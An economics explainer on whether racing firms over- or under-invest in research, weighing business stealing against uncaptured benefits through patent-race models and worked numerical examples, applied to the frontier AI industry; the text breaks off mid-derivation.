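# Business stealing versus uncaptured benefits in research races, and the case of frontier AI

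## What does it mean to spend too much or too little on research?

In a research race, several firms spend money pursuing the same discovery, and the first to make it takes most of the reward. When the reward is a patent, economists call the contest a patent race, and they have modelled such races since the late 1970s. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, poses the key policy question of whether racing firms do more or less research than would be best for society.

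Firms could spend too much or too little on research, because their reasons for doing it differ from society's in two opposing ways. First, a firm that succeeds may take profit that a rival would otherwise have earned. Economists call this business stealing, though it implies nothing illegal, and it makes research worth more to the firm than to society. Second, the firm keeps only part of the value it creates, because buyers, imitators and later researchers get some of it without paying. Appropriability is the extent to which those who pay for research can keep its value. When it is incomplete, research is worth less to the firm than to society.

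### Private and social accounts

A firm considering a research project compares its own expected profit with its own cost. Expected profit is the profit from success multiplied by the chance of success, so a one-in-four chance of earning $400 million is worth about $100 million to a firm that can bear the risk. The firm's managers have no commercial reason to subtract the profit a competitor will lose or to add what customers gain beyond the price they pay.

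The social optimum is the research effort that maximises total benefits to everyone minus total research costs. Private firms over-invest when their combined effort exceeds that level and under-invest when it falls short. Both terms are relative to the optimum, so an industry can spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still under-invest if the total benefits of further research would exceed its cost.

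Whether a firm spends too much or too little on research depends on how much society gains from the last dollar spent, compared with what that dollar could earn elsewhere. The private return is the yearly gain to the firm from one more dollar of research, and the social return is the yearly gain to society as a whole. Suppose investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere. A firm funds its most promising projects first and stops when the private return on the next dollar has fallen to 10%. It has spent too little if the next dollar would still have brought society 30% a year, and too much if its last dollars brought society only 4%. A research programme can therefore be very valuable in total even if the last tenth of its spending is wasted, and you can't detect that waste from the programme's average return.

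### Where the profit comes from, and who else gains or loses

An innovator's profit has two sources, which look the same in its accounts. Some of the profit comes from new value, as when a company develops the first drug for an untreated disease and sells patients something they could not have had before. The rest comes from sales that rivals used to make. A company that brings out a sixth drug for a disease with five good treatments will get most of its customers from people who were already buying one of the five.

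*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) defines business stealing for markets in general. It occurs when established firms sell less because a new firm has entered. The new firm's contribution to society is then its own profit minus the social value of the output that the established firms stop producing. That value is net of production costs, because the established firms also stop paying for the labour and materials behind the lost sales. If their price had only just covered the cost of the last unit, society would lose nothing from the displaced sales. Business stealing is a problem where prices are well above that cost, as they usually are in industries that depend on research.

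Buyers are normally the largest group of outsiders to gain. Their gain, called consumer surplus, is what they would have been willing to pay for a product minus what they do pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a service and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30. Buyers keep some surplus even when the seller is a monopolist. In the simplest textbook market, with a straight-line demand curve and a single price, that surplus is half the monopolist's profit. So a product that would cost slightly more to develop than it would earn in profit never reaches the market, even though society would have gained from it.

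Imitators and researchers who build on the discovery also gain. Both benefit from a knowledge spillover, meaning useful knowledge that reaches other firms or researchers without payment. Later researchers can also lose, however, if the easy discoveries have already been made. Displaced firms lose the profit on the customers who leave them. The same company can both gain and lose from another firm's research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, point out that a firm's research helps firms that work with similar technology and hurts firms that sell to the same customers. They note that if the harm is large enough relative to the help, the result is an "arms race" with too much research. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, call both effects spillovers, one positive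 and one negative, but "knowledge spillover" always means the positive one.

Researchers also waste effort when many of them chase the same ideas and duplicate one another's work. *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a paper on research and economic growth, models this congestion together with uncaptured surplus, knowledge spillovers and creative destruction, in which new products wipe out the profits of old ones. Uncaptured surplus and beneficial spillovers lead firms to do too little research, while creative destruction and congestion lead them to do too much.

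A hypothetical firm can develop the same product for either of two markets, and the research would cost $60 million either way. In the crowded market, customers already pay high prices for good substitutes. In the empty market, no existing product meets the need, but imitators will arrive quickly and keep the price down.

| $ million | Crowded market | Empty market |
|---|---|---|
| Innovator's profit, before research cost | +100 | +40 |
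| Consumer surplus | +10 | +70 |
| Gain to imitators and later researchers | 0 | +30 |
| Profit lost by displaced firms | −80 | 0 |
| Research cost | −60 | −60 |
| Net gain to the innovator | +40 | −20 |
| Net gain to society | −30 | +80 |

The firm will develop the product for the crowded market and not the one for the empty market, although society would be better off with the opposite choice. Nobody broke a rule, and the firm read its own figures correctly in both cases.

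### The symbols

Let n be the number of racing firms. All amounts are present values, meaning future sums converted into what they are worth today.

- V is the prize, the profit to the firm that wins the race.
- U is the runner-up payoff, the profit to each firm that loses, for instance by imitating the winner.
- S is the outside benefit, the net value of the discovery to everyone except the racing firms.
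- W is the social value, the whole value of the discovery: W = V + (n − 1)U + S.

The social value W does not include the cost of the research, which has to be subtracted separately to find the social optimum. The capture share is the fraction of W that the racing firms together keep, (V + (n − 1)U)/W. With three firms, a prize V of 100, a runner-up payoff U of 10 each and an outside benefit of 180, W is 100 + 20 + 180 = 300, and the capture share is 120/300, or 40%.

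In the table only one firm does research, so n is 1. In the empty market, V = 40 and S = 100, so the capture share is 40/140, or about 29%. In the crowded market, V = 100 and S = −70, because the displaced firms lose 80 while buyers gain 10. Social value is then 30, and the capture share is 100/30, or about 3.3. A capture share above one means the innovator earns more than the discovery is worth to society, at the expense of firms outside the race.

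The capture share does not measure business stealing between the racing firms. In the three-firm race, W is 300 whichever firm wins. A firm that spends heavily to beat a rival by a single day gains V − U = 90, but society gains almost nothing, since it would have had the discovery a day later anyway. The incentive to win is strong even though the firms together keep only 40% of the value. We therefore can't conclude that firms do too little research just because their capture share is low, or too much just because they compete fiercely.

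### Effort, speed and the number of firms

"Too much research" can mean that firms use too many resources or that a discovery comes too soon. These often happen together, but not always. Ten laboratories running the same experiment use ten times the resources of one and may learn the answer no earlier. Research can also move too fast without any duplication, because crash programmes are expensive and an early discovery may do harm that more time to prepare would have prevented.

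*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares how fast competing AI laboratories develop with how fast they would develop under a common rule. Its benchmark is the laboratories' joint interest, which includes avoiding a catastrophe that would destroy them all. This benchmark excludes consumer surplus and losses to people outside the laboratories. A pace that is too fast by this standard could still be too slow for society if buyers stand to gain a great deal, or even more excessive than the standard implies if outsiders would bear most of the damage.

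How much effort each firm makes is also a separate question from how many firms compete. If a discovery depends mostly on luck and one laboratory would need ten years on average, two working independently would need five, and four would need two and a half. Two laboratories could also reach two and a half years if each doubled its chances. The costs would differ, because four laboratories need four sets of equipment, while two enlarged teams may find that each additional researcher contributes less than the one before. Belleflamme quotes a survey that warns that firms can invest faster than is socially optimal while too many of them pursue the same goal.

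Mankiw and Whinston consider only the number of firms. In their model, each firm pays a fixed cost to enter a market. They compare how many firms enter freely with how many a planner would admit, taking firms' behavior after entry as given. With identical products and a straight-line demand curve, seven firms enter where three would be best, and twenty-six enter where eight would be best. Too many firms enter because each counts the customers it takes from others as a gain. The harm is smaller than the number of extra firms suggests. Society loses 7.8% of the most the market could yield before entry costs when seven firms enter instead of three, and 3.8% when twenty-six enter instead of eight.

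Their result can reverse when products differ. A newcomer with a distinctive product gives buyers more variety but cannot charge for all of that benefit, so it may not enter the market when it should. Similarly, in research, Belleflamme draws on earlier work to observe that rivals with different ideas for solving a problem raise the chance that somebody solves it, whereas rivals with the same idea mostly duplicate each other's work. The number of competitors that is too many therefore depends on how similar their approaches are.

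### Why the question matters for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in a very large race of this kind. According to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest US technology firms made capital investments of $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026 (not all of it for AI). The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. The leaders are close together. On Artificial Analysis' composite of tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, Anthropic's model scores 65 points (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence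 Index*, 2026). Other measures rank the companies differently. In one week of blind votes by users in November, Google came first with 1526 points, ahead of Meta with 1511 and Anthropic with 1507 (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, Google's 19-point lead over Anthropic means that voters prefer Google's model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best public one in early December.

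Several well-funded firms are spending heavily on very similar products, and none is far ahead. Some of the money each firm hopes to earn would otherwise go to a rival, while some of the value it creates goes to users and imitators who pay little or nothing for it. Which of these effects has more influence on the decisions of frontier AI developers, and do they do more research than is socially optimal, or less?

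## Why does a race for one prize push effort too high?

Suppose a discovery will be worth $100 million a year to the world forever. At an interest rate of 5%, its present value is $2 billion. Two firms are working on it, and one finishes three months before the other would have. The winner has given the world three extra months of the discovery, worth about $25 million, rather than the full $2 billion.

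The winner's reward is far larger. If the winning firm gets a 20-year patent and can collect $30 million of the $100 million each year, the patent is worth about $375 million, and the firm would pay almost that much for research that moved it from second place to first. Nearly all of this money would otherwise have gone to the rival, which would have obtained the same patent and charged the same prices. The extra research is worth fifteen times as much to the firm as to society.

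The size of the mismatch depends on how far behind the rival is. The patent is worth $375 million regardless, but society would gain about $270,000 from the winner's work if the rival were one day behind and nearly $800 million if it were ten years behind.

### The private value of knowing first

Economists traditionally held that inventors do too little research because they cannot collect the full value of what they find. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) described an incentive to do too much, because someone who learns a fact before everybody else can profit from it even if the fact is useless to society.

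His main example is a community whose members trade claims to next year's corn. Each person will have 200 units if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and nobody can store corn or plant more. A person who learns privately that conditions will be good can sell claims to corn in bad conditions, buy more claims to corn in good conditions, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learned the news at once, prices would change immediately and each person would still eat 200 units. An individual would therefore pay a good deal for news that is worth nothing to the community as a whole.

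News becomes useful to society once people can change what they produce in response to it. But the informed person's trading profit is still mostly a transfer from whoever took the other side of the trade. Differences of opinion make the problem worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and reveals which horse is fastest, information worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets would not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each sure of his own horse, would share the cost.

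He applied the argument to invention through the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794. Whitney spent years trying to enforce the patent, with little success. But Whitney was the first to know that the machine would affect the prices of cotton, slaves and cotton-growing land, and he could have traded on that knowledge. An inventor who held a perfect patent would already collect the whole benefit of the invention, so any trading profit would make the reward too large.

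Hirshleifer's inventor profits by speculating, and nobody in the model races for a patent. Nor did Hirshleifer conclude that inventors do too much research. A small improvement in locomotives might reroute a railway and transform land values, while a great invention might barely move prices. An inventor with a modest fortune also can't speculate on a large scale, and many other events could move the price of cotton in the meantime.

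### Arriving too early

Yoram Barzel argued in 1968 that competition to own an innovation brings it into use too soon. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* restates the argument with a farming example. Some farmers have equipment and labour that earn 200 a year in the East. They could move these to an empty plot in the West, where the yield is rising by 10 a year and will reach 200 in year t. The best plan is to move in year t.

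But the law gives the plot permanently to whoever occupies it first, and a farmer who waits until year t will find somebody already there. It therefore pays to move a year early, accepting 190 instead of 200 that year in return for all the later years in which the plot earns more than 200. Another farmer, expecting this, will move two years early, and so on. At a discount rate of 10%, this stops ten years before t, when the plot yields only 100. Valued at year t, the income above 200 in all later years is worth 1,100. The ten years of losses, with interest, also come to 1,100, so the race uses up everything that society could have gained from the new farm.

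The farmers lose the whole gain only if they are alike. A farmer who could work the western plot more cheaply than the others would need to move only slightly before the next most eager farmer, and would keep some of the gain.

A government can prevent the early rush by claiming the land and auctioning it. Bidders then pay the future surplus to the government, and the winner has no reason to move before year t. Haddock accepts that this works less well for inventions, because nobody can auction the rights to something nobody has imagined yet. A patent of limited length is a compromise. It offers a smaller prize than permanent ownership and so causes less haste, but a patent of zero length would give firms no reason to pay for costly research.

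### Races with uncertain dates

In the farmland example, everyone knows exactly when each move will be profitable. Research is less predictable, and the models of the late 1970s treated the date of discovery as random. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each of n identical firms spends an amount x once, at the start. This spending determines the firm's hazard rate h, its chance of making the discovery per unit of time. Spending more raises h, with diminishing returns after some point. The first firm to succeed takes the prize and the others get nothing.

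Let a be the combined hazard rate of a firm's rivals, r the interest rate, and V the value of the prize on the day of discovery. The firm's expected profit is

V × h / (a + h + r) − x.

The fraction combines the firm's chance of winning with a discount for the wait. If the prize is equal to the discovery's whole social value, society's expected benefit before costs is

V × (a + h) / (a + h + r).

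Suppose two firms are racing for a $2 billion prize and the interest rate is 5%. Each firm has a hazard rate of discovery of 0.20 a year, so it would need five years on average if it worked alone. If one firm raised its rate to 0.21, its own expected prize would rise by about $24 million and its rival's would fall by about $19 million. Society would gain the difference, about $5 million, because the discovery would come slightly earlier. If the extra research costs $15 million, the firm will go ahead, although society would lose about $10 million.

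For any small increase in speed, the firm's gain is (a + r)/r times society's gain. This ratio is 5 in the example and would be 17 with five firms of the same speed. Without rivals, a is zero and the ratio falls to 1. This leads to Loury's result that, with a fixed number of firms and a prize equal to the social value, each firm spends more than is socially optimal.

When more firms join the race, each spends less, but the first discovery still comes earlier. Too many firms also join if entry is free. If a laboratory must reach a certain size before it becomes efficient, firms keep entering until expected profit is zero, at which point the race costs as much as the prize is expected to be worth.

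Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, reached a similar but more qualified conclusion. They found that competition in research raises the amount of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, and that firms may do research too fast while taking too few risks. They also found that a monopolist sometimes has reason to make the discovery before any challenger can, so a race does not always displace the monopolist.

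Loury's result needs several assumptions. The firms are identical, pay at the start and succeed independently. Losers get nothing, so the runner-up payoff U is zero. The prize V equals the social value W, so there are no benefits that the firms cannot collect. If W were larger than V, the overspending could shrink or turn into underspending, depending on a condition that involves both gaps.

The model also leaves out experience. A firm that has searched for nine years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that has just begun. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. If past work does count, a follower that cannot jump into the lead will give up, even when it is almost as likely to win as the leader, so the vigorous competition in Loury's model may never happen.

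Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026) shows that the basic result does not depend on Loury's particular model of chance. Firms can choose any probabilities of success at each date, including some probability of never succeeding, but earlier success costs more. Whitmeyer compares the equilibrium, in which no firm could gain by changing its own plan, with the best plan that a planner could assign to every firm. By any given date, each firm is at least as likely to have made the discovery in the equilibrium as under the planner's plan.

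The reason is the same as in the three-month example. A firm that succeeds first counts the whole prize, while the planner subtracts the present value of what a rival would have delivered later. If the prize were the full $2 billion, the planner would subtract $1.975 billion and count only $25 million. Whitmeyer keeps the winner-take-all rule and, like Loury, sets the prize equal to social value, so his theorem doesn't cover the case where outsiders benefit. It covers many more kinds of research technology, but takes the number of firms as given. In some versions of the model, firms that hurry make further hurrying more expensive, which weakens the result a little by limiting how far the race can go.

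### Duplicated effort and losses to rivals

People often use "duplication" for two different problems. For example, course notes on Loury's paper attribute each firm's overspending to duplication of effort, but the formula under that label corrects for the profit that rivals lose.

Duplicated effort and business stealing can each occur without the other. Two government laboratories can unknowingly run the same experiment, even though neither wants the other's money. When business stealing does occur, the transfer of profit from loser to winner wastes nothing in itself, but society loses the money that firms spend to bring it about. In the farmland example, this spending consumed the entire surplus even though nobody built a second farm.

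Duplicated work and the wish to beat a rival also need different remedies. If firms published their results every week, they would repeat less of each other's work, but each would still want to finish first. A merger would remove the wish to beat the rival, since one owner would collect the prize either way. But the merged firm might still duplicate work, because it kept both laboratories or because its managers didn't notice the overlap.

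A contest for a prize of fixed size isolates the effect of rivalry. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2016) studies one in which each player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If n players choose their efforts at the same time, together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, so two players spend half of it and ten spend 90%. All of that spending is wasted if the prize would exist anyway, as when firms lobby for a monopoly.

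Total effort rises when players can see one another's efforts, because early movers spend more to discourage later ones. Five players who move in turn, each seeing the earlier players' efforts, spend more in total than 24 who choose at the same time, and therefore more than 95% of the prize. Hinnosaar notes that higher effort can be useful in some settings. In research, it can raise the chance of a breakthrough, and a sponsor who wants more effort should make progress public.

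The loser of a research race cannot recover what it has already spent, and buyers face a single patent holder whichever firm wins. Business stealing works differently when a firm enters an existing market, as in Mankiw and Whinston's model. The firms that lose sales there save the cost of making the lost units, and buyers may pay less because there are more sellers. Haddock similarly contrasts research races with entry into a monopolised industry, where buyers gain more than the established firm loses.

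### When parallel attempts are worth paying for

A planner with no rivals to beat would often run several laboratories at once. Suppose each attempt at the $2 billion discovery has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others. One laboratory gives a 30% chance of making the discovery, two give 51%, and three give 65.7%. The third adds 14.7 percentage points, worth $294 million, so the planner should fund it if it costs less than that. Its work will have been unnecessary if another laboratory succeeds, but nobody can know this in advance.

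Belleflamme cites another argument for parallel work, that races speed up progress because almost any approach may succeed if enough people try it. He also quotes a survey in which some scholars propose patent rules that vary by industry, with broad protection in fields such as computing, where firms have many good ideas that don't compete, and narrower protection in some others.

These arguments work better against the objection about duplication than against the one about business stealing. If all three laboratories have an equal chance at a prize of $2 billion, the third expects to collect $438 million. It will enter at a cost of $400 million, although it adds only $294 million to society's expected benefit. The other $144 million comes from its two rivals, whose expected prizes fall from $510 million each to $438 million. Firms in Loury's model also succeed independently, so the model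 already counts the full benefit of parallel attempts in bringing the discovery forward, and each firm still spends too much.

Racing firms may choose the same approach. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that Loury, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, had only partly addressed which approaches firms pursue. A small example shows why the choice can go wrong. Two laboratories can each try method A, which has a 50% chance of working, or method B, which has a 30% chance. If a method works, it works for every laboratory that tries it, and if both laboratories succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

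A planner would put one laboratory on each method, for a 65% chance of a discovery. But a laboratory that joins its rival on method A has a 25% chance of the prize, compared with 22.5% if it tries method B alone. Both laboratories therefore choose A, and the chance of a discovery falls to 50%. If a discovery is worth $2 billion, this crowding costs society $300 million on average, even if the two laboratories spend exactly as much as the planner would.

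## Why do benefits that others enjoy push effort too low?

In Loury's model, the winner of a race collects the whole value of the discovery, but few real inventors capture nearly that much. Arrow (1962) gave the classic explanation in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He treated research as the production of knowledge and argued that knowledge is hard to sell.

Knowledge can be expensive to produce and almost free to copy. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million finding a better way to harden steel, and any steelmaker could learn the method from a ten-page document. Once the document exists, society does best if every steelmaker can read it for free, because one more reader costs nothing. But if the document is free, the laboratory never recovers its $10 million, so it has no commercial reason to do the research.

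Charging for the document is also difficult. Without legal protection, the first buyer can copy it and sell the copies, so the price soon falls to almost nothing. Buyers can't tell what the method is worth until they have read it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. The laboratory could keep the method secret and use it only in its own furnaces, but other steelmakers might have made better use of it.

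Patents turn knowledge into property, but Lucking and colleagues call them highly imperfect at doing so. Arrow observed that anyone who uses knowledge productively reveals part of it, and that employees take what they know to their next employer. When a patent does work, some firms that would have used the method for free will not pay for it, so a stronger patent gives inventors more reason to search but leaves their discoveries less widely used.

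Arrow gave risk as another reason for too little research. Inventors cannot buy insurance against failure, because being insured would give them less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk across many small projects, but only imperfectly. Arrow concluded that private firms would under-invest in research, especially basic research. His argument does not include the losses that racing firms impose on one another, because his inventor has no rival working on the same invention.

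### What buyers keep

Even a perfect patent leaves part of an invention's value with the buyers. Suppose a firm invents a product that costs $20 a unit to make. Nobody would pay more than $100 for it, and each $1 cut in the price brings in one more buyer a year. If the firm sold it at cost, 80 people would buy it each year and their total surplus would be ½ × 80 × $80 = $3,200, but the firm would earn nothing towards its research.

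A monopolist that must charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging $60, halfway between the cost and the highest price anyone would pay. It then sells 40 units at a profit of $40 each. Another 40 people go without the product because they would pay more than the $20 it costs to make, but less than $60.

| | $ a year | Share of available surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's profit | 1,600 | 1/2 |
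| Buyers' surplus | 800 | 1/4 |
| Lost because the price is above cost | 800 | 1/4 |

The proportions are the same for any straight-line demand curve. Let a be the highest price anyone would pay, c the cost of a unit, and b the price cut needed to sell one more unit. The available surplus is (a − c)²/2b, the profit is (a − c)²/4b, and the buyers' surplus and the loss are each (a − c)²/8b. Society receives the profit and the buyers' surplus, which total $2,400 in the example, and the firm keeps two thirds of that, or $1,600, even without imitators. If the research cost the equivalent of $2,000 a year, the product would be worth developing, but no firm would develop it because the research would cost more than the profit.

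The monopolist's two-thirds share comes from assuming a straight-line demand curve. If a 1% rise in price always cut sales by about 2%, the monopolist would keep only a third of the realised value. A firm that could charge each buyer the most they would pay would keep all of it.

Arrow's own example is a cheaper way of making an existing product. Suppose the demand curve is the same, but competing firms already sell the product at $60, their cost of production. An inventor who cuts that cost to $50 would like those firms to charge $75, but they can go back to the old method and sell at $60. The inventor can therefore charge a royalty of at most $10 a unit. Buyers still pay $60, and the inventor keeps the whole realised gain of $400.

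If the new method cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable price is $55, below the old price. The inventor now collects $45 on each of 45 units, or $2,025, while buyers gain about $210 from the lower price, so the inventor's share is about 90%. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions. The extreme case is a wholly new product, where the inventor's share falls to two thirds because buyers had nothing comparable before.

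Some companies keep only a small share of the benefits their products create. Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies*, estimated that the companies behind the HIV/AIDS drugs introduced from the late 1980s kept only 5% of the surplus the drugs created. Patients paid high prices every year, but the treatment was worth far more to them than what they paid.

### What imitators pass on

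Imitation ends the monopoly, and most of the inventor's lost profit goes to buyers through lower prices. In the $60 example, suppose the patent lasts 20 years, competition then cuts the price to $20, and the interest rate is 5%. The inventor collects $1,600 a year for 20 years, worth about $20,000 today. Society gets $2,400 a year for those 20 years and $3,200 a year from then on, worth about $54,000 today. The inventor's share is 37% rather than two thirds.

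If competitors copy the product after three years instead, the inventor's profit is worth about $4,400 and the product's value to society rises to about $62,000. The share is then 7%. Faster imitation makes the product more useful once it exists, and Arrow accepted that the difficulty of owning knowledge is an advantage from that point of view. But an inventor who expected to be copied within three years would not spend more than $4,400 on the research. (Imitation can also change how hard firms race, which is a separate matter from the value they lose.)

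### Later research and later products

Inventors find it hardest to collect payment from other inventors. In one of Arrow's examples, elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might oblige furnace makers to pay for using that fact. But another researcher may read about the result, test chemically related metals and find a better one. In principle, that researcher owes something to the first, and so does everyone who profits from the better metal. No patent office could track all these debts, so patent law covers only a narrow part of the knowledge that inventors produce.

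The value of an idea for future research is also harder to guess than its value in a factory, so firms are likely to offer too little for it. Basic research suffers most because its results are useful only to other researchers. A company can profit from basic research only by keeping the results from others, which slows the research that would build on them. In Arrow's day, universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research.

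These benefits can last for centuries. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) gives the example of calculus, which mathematicians invented in the 17th century and people still use. It also cites electricity and the computer, from which other firms built whole industries.

Firms that use a product as an input gain from innovation even when they invent nothing. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, shows why the innovator is not paid for all of this gain. Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 million a year making parts that sell for $12 million, and a new process yields 1% more parts from the same materials and labour. If the manufacturer keeps its output the same, it saves 1% of its costs, or $100,000, but the extra parts would be worth $120,000 to its customers.

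The manufacturer does not collect the other $20,000, because to sell more parts it has to lower the price of all of them, which benefits its customers. If those customers are firms that add their own markup, the extra output is worth still more by the time it reaches the final buyer. For public companies in the United States in 2015, Okumura estimates that the missing markups averaged 14% or 26% of the innovator's cost saving, depending on how markups are measured. Somewhat less than half of that came from markups added by firms further along the supply chain. This loss is small compared with the others, but it occurs even when nobody copies the process.

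### Nordhaus's 2.2%

The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of technological progress in the US economy, excluding farming and government, from 1948 to 2001. This is the most quoted estimate of what innovators keep, and it counts only their profit beyond a normal return on investment and risk.

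In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of production. At first the innovator keeps part of the saving by holding the price above the new cost, and customers receive the rest. The innovator's part then shrinks each year as patents expire, imitators arrive and better methods appear. From data on productivity and profits, he estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the saving. He judged that their profit then declines by about 20% a year.

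Together the two figures produce the low result. Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever. The innovator collects $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, while the full $100 saving continues. At a discount rate of 9%, the innovator's profits are worth about 2.2% of the saving in present value. If profits declined by 10% a year instead of 20%, the share would be 3.3%, and if they never declined it would be 7%. A lower discount rate reduces the share, to 1.4% at a rate of 5%, because it gives more weight to distant years in which the innovator earns almost nothing.

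A blogger at Econlib (2004) found the 2.2% figure unsurprising, since corporate profits were only 10 or 15% of GDP and much of that was an ordinary return on buildings and equipment, but preferred a range of estimates to a single number. The economic historian Joel Mokyr applied the 2.2% to eighteenth-century Britain, arguing that inventors then surely did no better. In Overcoming Bias' *Inventors Two Cents*, which quotes Mokyr, the writer doubted that inventors' share was as low as 2% but expected it to be well below 100%.

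The 2.2% figure is an average over drug companies, retailers, chipmakers and everyone else, and nothing in the model implies that it should hold in other centuries or in a single industry. It also compares innovators' profits with the value of all productivity growth, some of which comes from public research or from workers getting better at their jobs with practice. No company could have charged for those gains, so companies probably kept a larger share of the value of their own inventions. But productivity statistics miss much of the benefit of better health and new products, and counting it would make the share smaller.

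The figure is also easy to misread, because it leaves out the income that covers an innovator's costs. Jones and Summers show how much this matters by asking what would happen if the US did no innovation for one year and then resumed exactly where it had stopped. The country would save a year's research and development costs, about 2.7% of GDP. But it would lose a year's growth in income per person, leaving it about 1.8% poorer in every later year than it would otherwise have been. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 36% of a year's GDP, or about $13 for each dollar saved on research.

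If innovators received only 2.2% of that $13, they would get 29 cents for each dollar they spent and would soon stop. The 2.2% must therefore be what they keep after covering their costs. Research costs are about 7.5% of the benefit in this calculation, so if innovators paid for all the research, the capture share, which counts profit before research costs, would have to be close to 10%. This is only a rough check, since governments pay for part of the research. Jones and Summers also lower their estimate of the benefit per dollar to account for delays and for the equipment that new ideas require, which would make the necessary share larger.

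### Estimates for new products

In more recent work, Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues found that producers keep much more. In *New Products*, they studied announcements of new products by US public companies from 2002 to 2021. On the day of an announcement, the company's share price rose on average about 0.29% more than the market's movements would predict. They used these price changes to estimate the yearly profit investors expected, and a model of competition among the companies to estimate what buyers gained and rivals lost. Producers received about 60% of the total gain.

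That figure depends on the method. *New Products* (2025), a version for an October conference, again puts the producers' share at 60% but estimates the total gain at 0.2–0.4% of GDP a year. A separate version of *New Products* puts the share at 39% and the total gain at 0.9–2.2% of GDP. All the versions find that producers do better from new products than from existing ones, because companies with a lot of market power introduce most of the new ones. *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly* (Pellegrino, 2025) estimates that buyers' surplus from existing and new products together is almost three times profits, so producers keep a little over a quarter of the combined gain.

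The model also assumes straight-line demand. Under that assumption, a company with no close competitors would keep two thirds of the gain from any improvement, so a result of 60% is not very surprising. Mukherjee and colleagues count what buyers gain only for as long as the product itself earns profits. They leave out the cheap copies that come later and the research that builds on the product, whereas Nordhaus treats each improvement in productivity as permanent. Both estimates can therefore be roughly right, because a company may keep half the value of a product while selling it but only a few per cent of everything that eventually follows from it.

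### When a small share is enough

A low capture share reduces research only when it changes a company's decision to invest. Suppose a drug is worth $10 billion to society and its developer can keep 5%, or $500 million. If the research costs $300 million, the company will do it, and a larger share would move money from patients to the company without producing the drug any sooner. If the research costs $700 million, the company won't do it, and society loses a net benefit of more than $9 billion. The harm from incomplete appropriability comes from projects like the second one, and we can't tell from the average share how many there are.

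Innovation can also cause losses that the innovator doesn't bear. When a small company cuts its costs and expands, it draws workers away from larger rivals. Those rivals usually charge higher markups, so the workers' output there was worth more to buyers, relative to their wages, than their output at the small company. Okumura finds that for companies that make 56% of sales, the gain or loss from such shifts exceeds a tenth of the innovator's private return. For innovators with less than 5% of their market, the effect is negative.

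In a race, even a small share of a discovery's value can be too large a reward. An inventor who kept 2.2% of the $2 billion discovery in the earlier example would receive $44 million. If nobody else would ever have made the discovery, that is about one forty-fifth of what the inventor contributed. But if a rival was three months behind, the inventor added only $25 million, so $44 million is too much. The reward would match the contribution if the rival was a little over five months behind.

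## When both forces act, which one wins?

In the examples so far, the rival was a known number of months behind. Real firms don't know the gap, and it depends partly on their own spending. To weigh the two forces, we need a model in which firms choose their speed and outsiders receive part of the value.

### A race with running costs

In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) keeps his race but adds a running cost that each firm pays until one succeeds. This describes most laboratories better, since a laboratory that has lost can stop paying for the project. The added cost reverses Loury's result that each firm spends less when it faces more rivals. Each firm now spends more, because a firm with fast rivals has less to gain from letting the race continue. Firms still spend more than is socially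 optimal if the prize equals the social value.

Suppose each of n identical firms chooses a hazard rate h, which we can call its speed, and pays c(h) a year to maintain it. Each further increase in speed costs more than the last. As in Loury's race, the runner-up payoff U is zero. If firm i chooses speed hᵢ and the combined speed of all the firms is H, its expected profit is

(hᵢV − c(hᵢ)) / (r + H).

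The numerator is the firm's expected profit per year of racing, which is its yearly chance of winning times the prize, minus its running cost. Dividing by r + H converts this to a present value, allowing for interest and the chance that the race will end.

Let c′(h) be the extra running cost per unit of extra speed. A firm stops speeding up when

c′(h) = V − (hV − c)/(r + nh).

The last term is the firm's value from staying in the race. Winning today brings the prize V but ends the firm's chance of winning later, so the firm gains only V minus that value.

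A planner who controls all n firms and counts the whole social value would choose the common speed that maximises (nhW − nc(h))/(r + nh). The planner stops speeding up when

c′(h) = W − n(hW − c)/(r + nh).

Firms over-invest if, at the speed they choose, one more unit of speed costs more than it is worth to the planner. Putting the firm's condition in place of c′(h), this means

V − (hV − c)/(r + nh) > W − n(hW − c)/(r + nh).

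Multiplying both sides by r + nh gives rV + (n − 1)hV + c > rW + nc, which simplifies to

**(n − 1)(hV − c) > r(W − V).**

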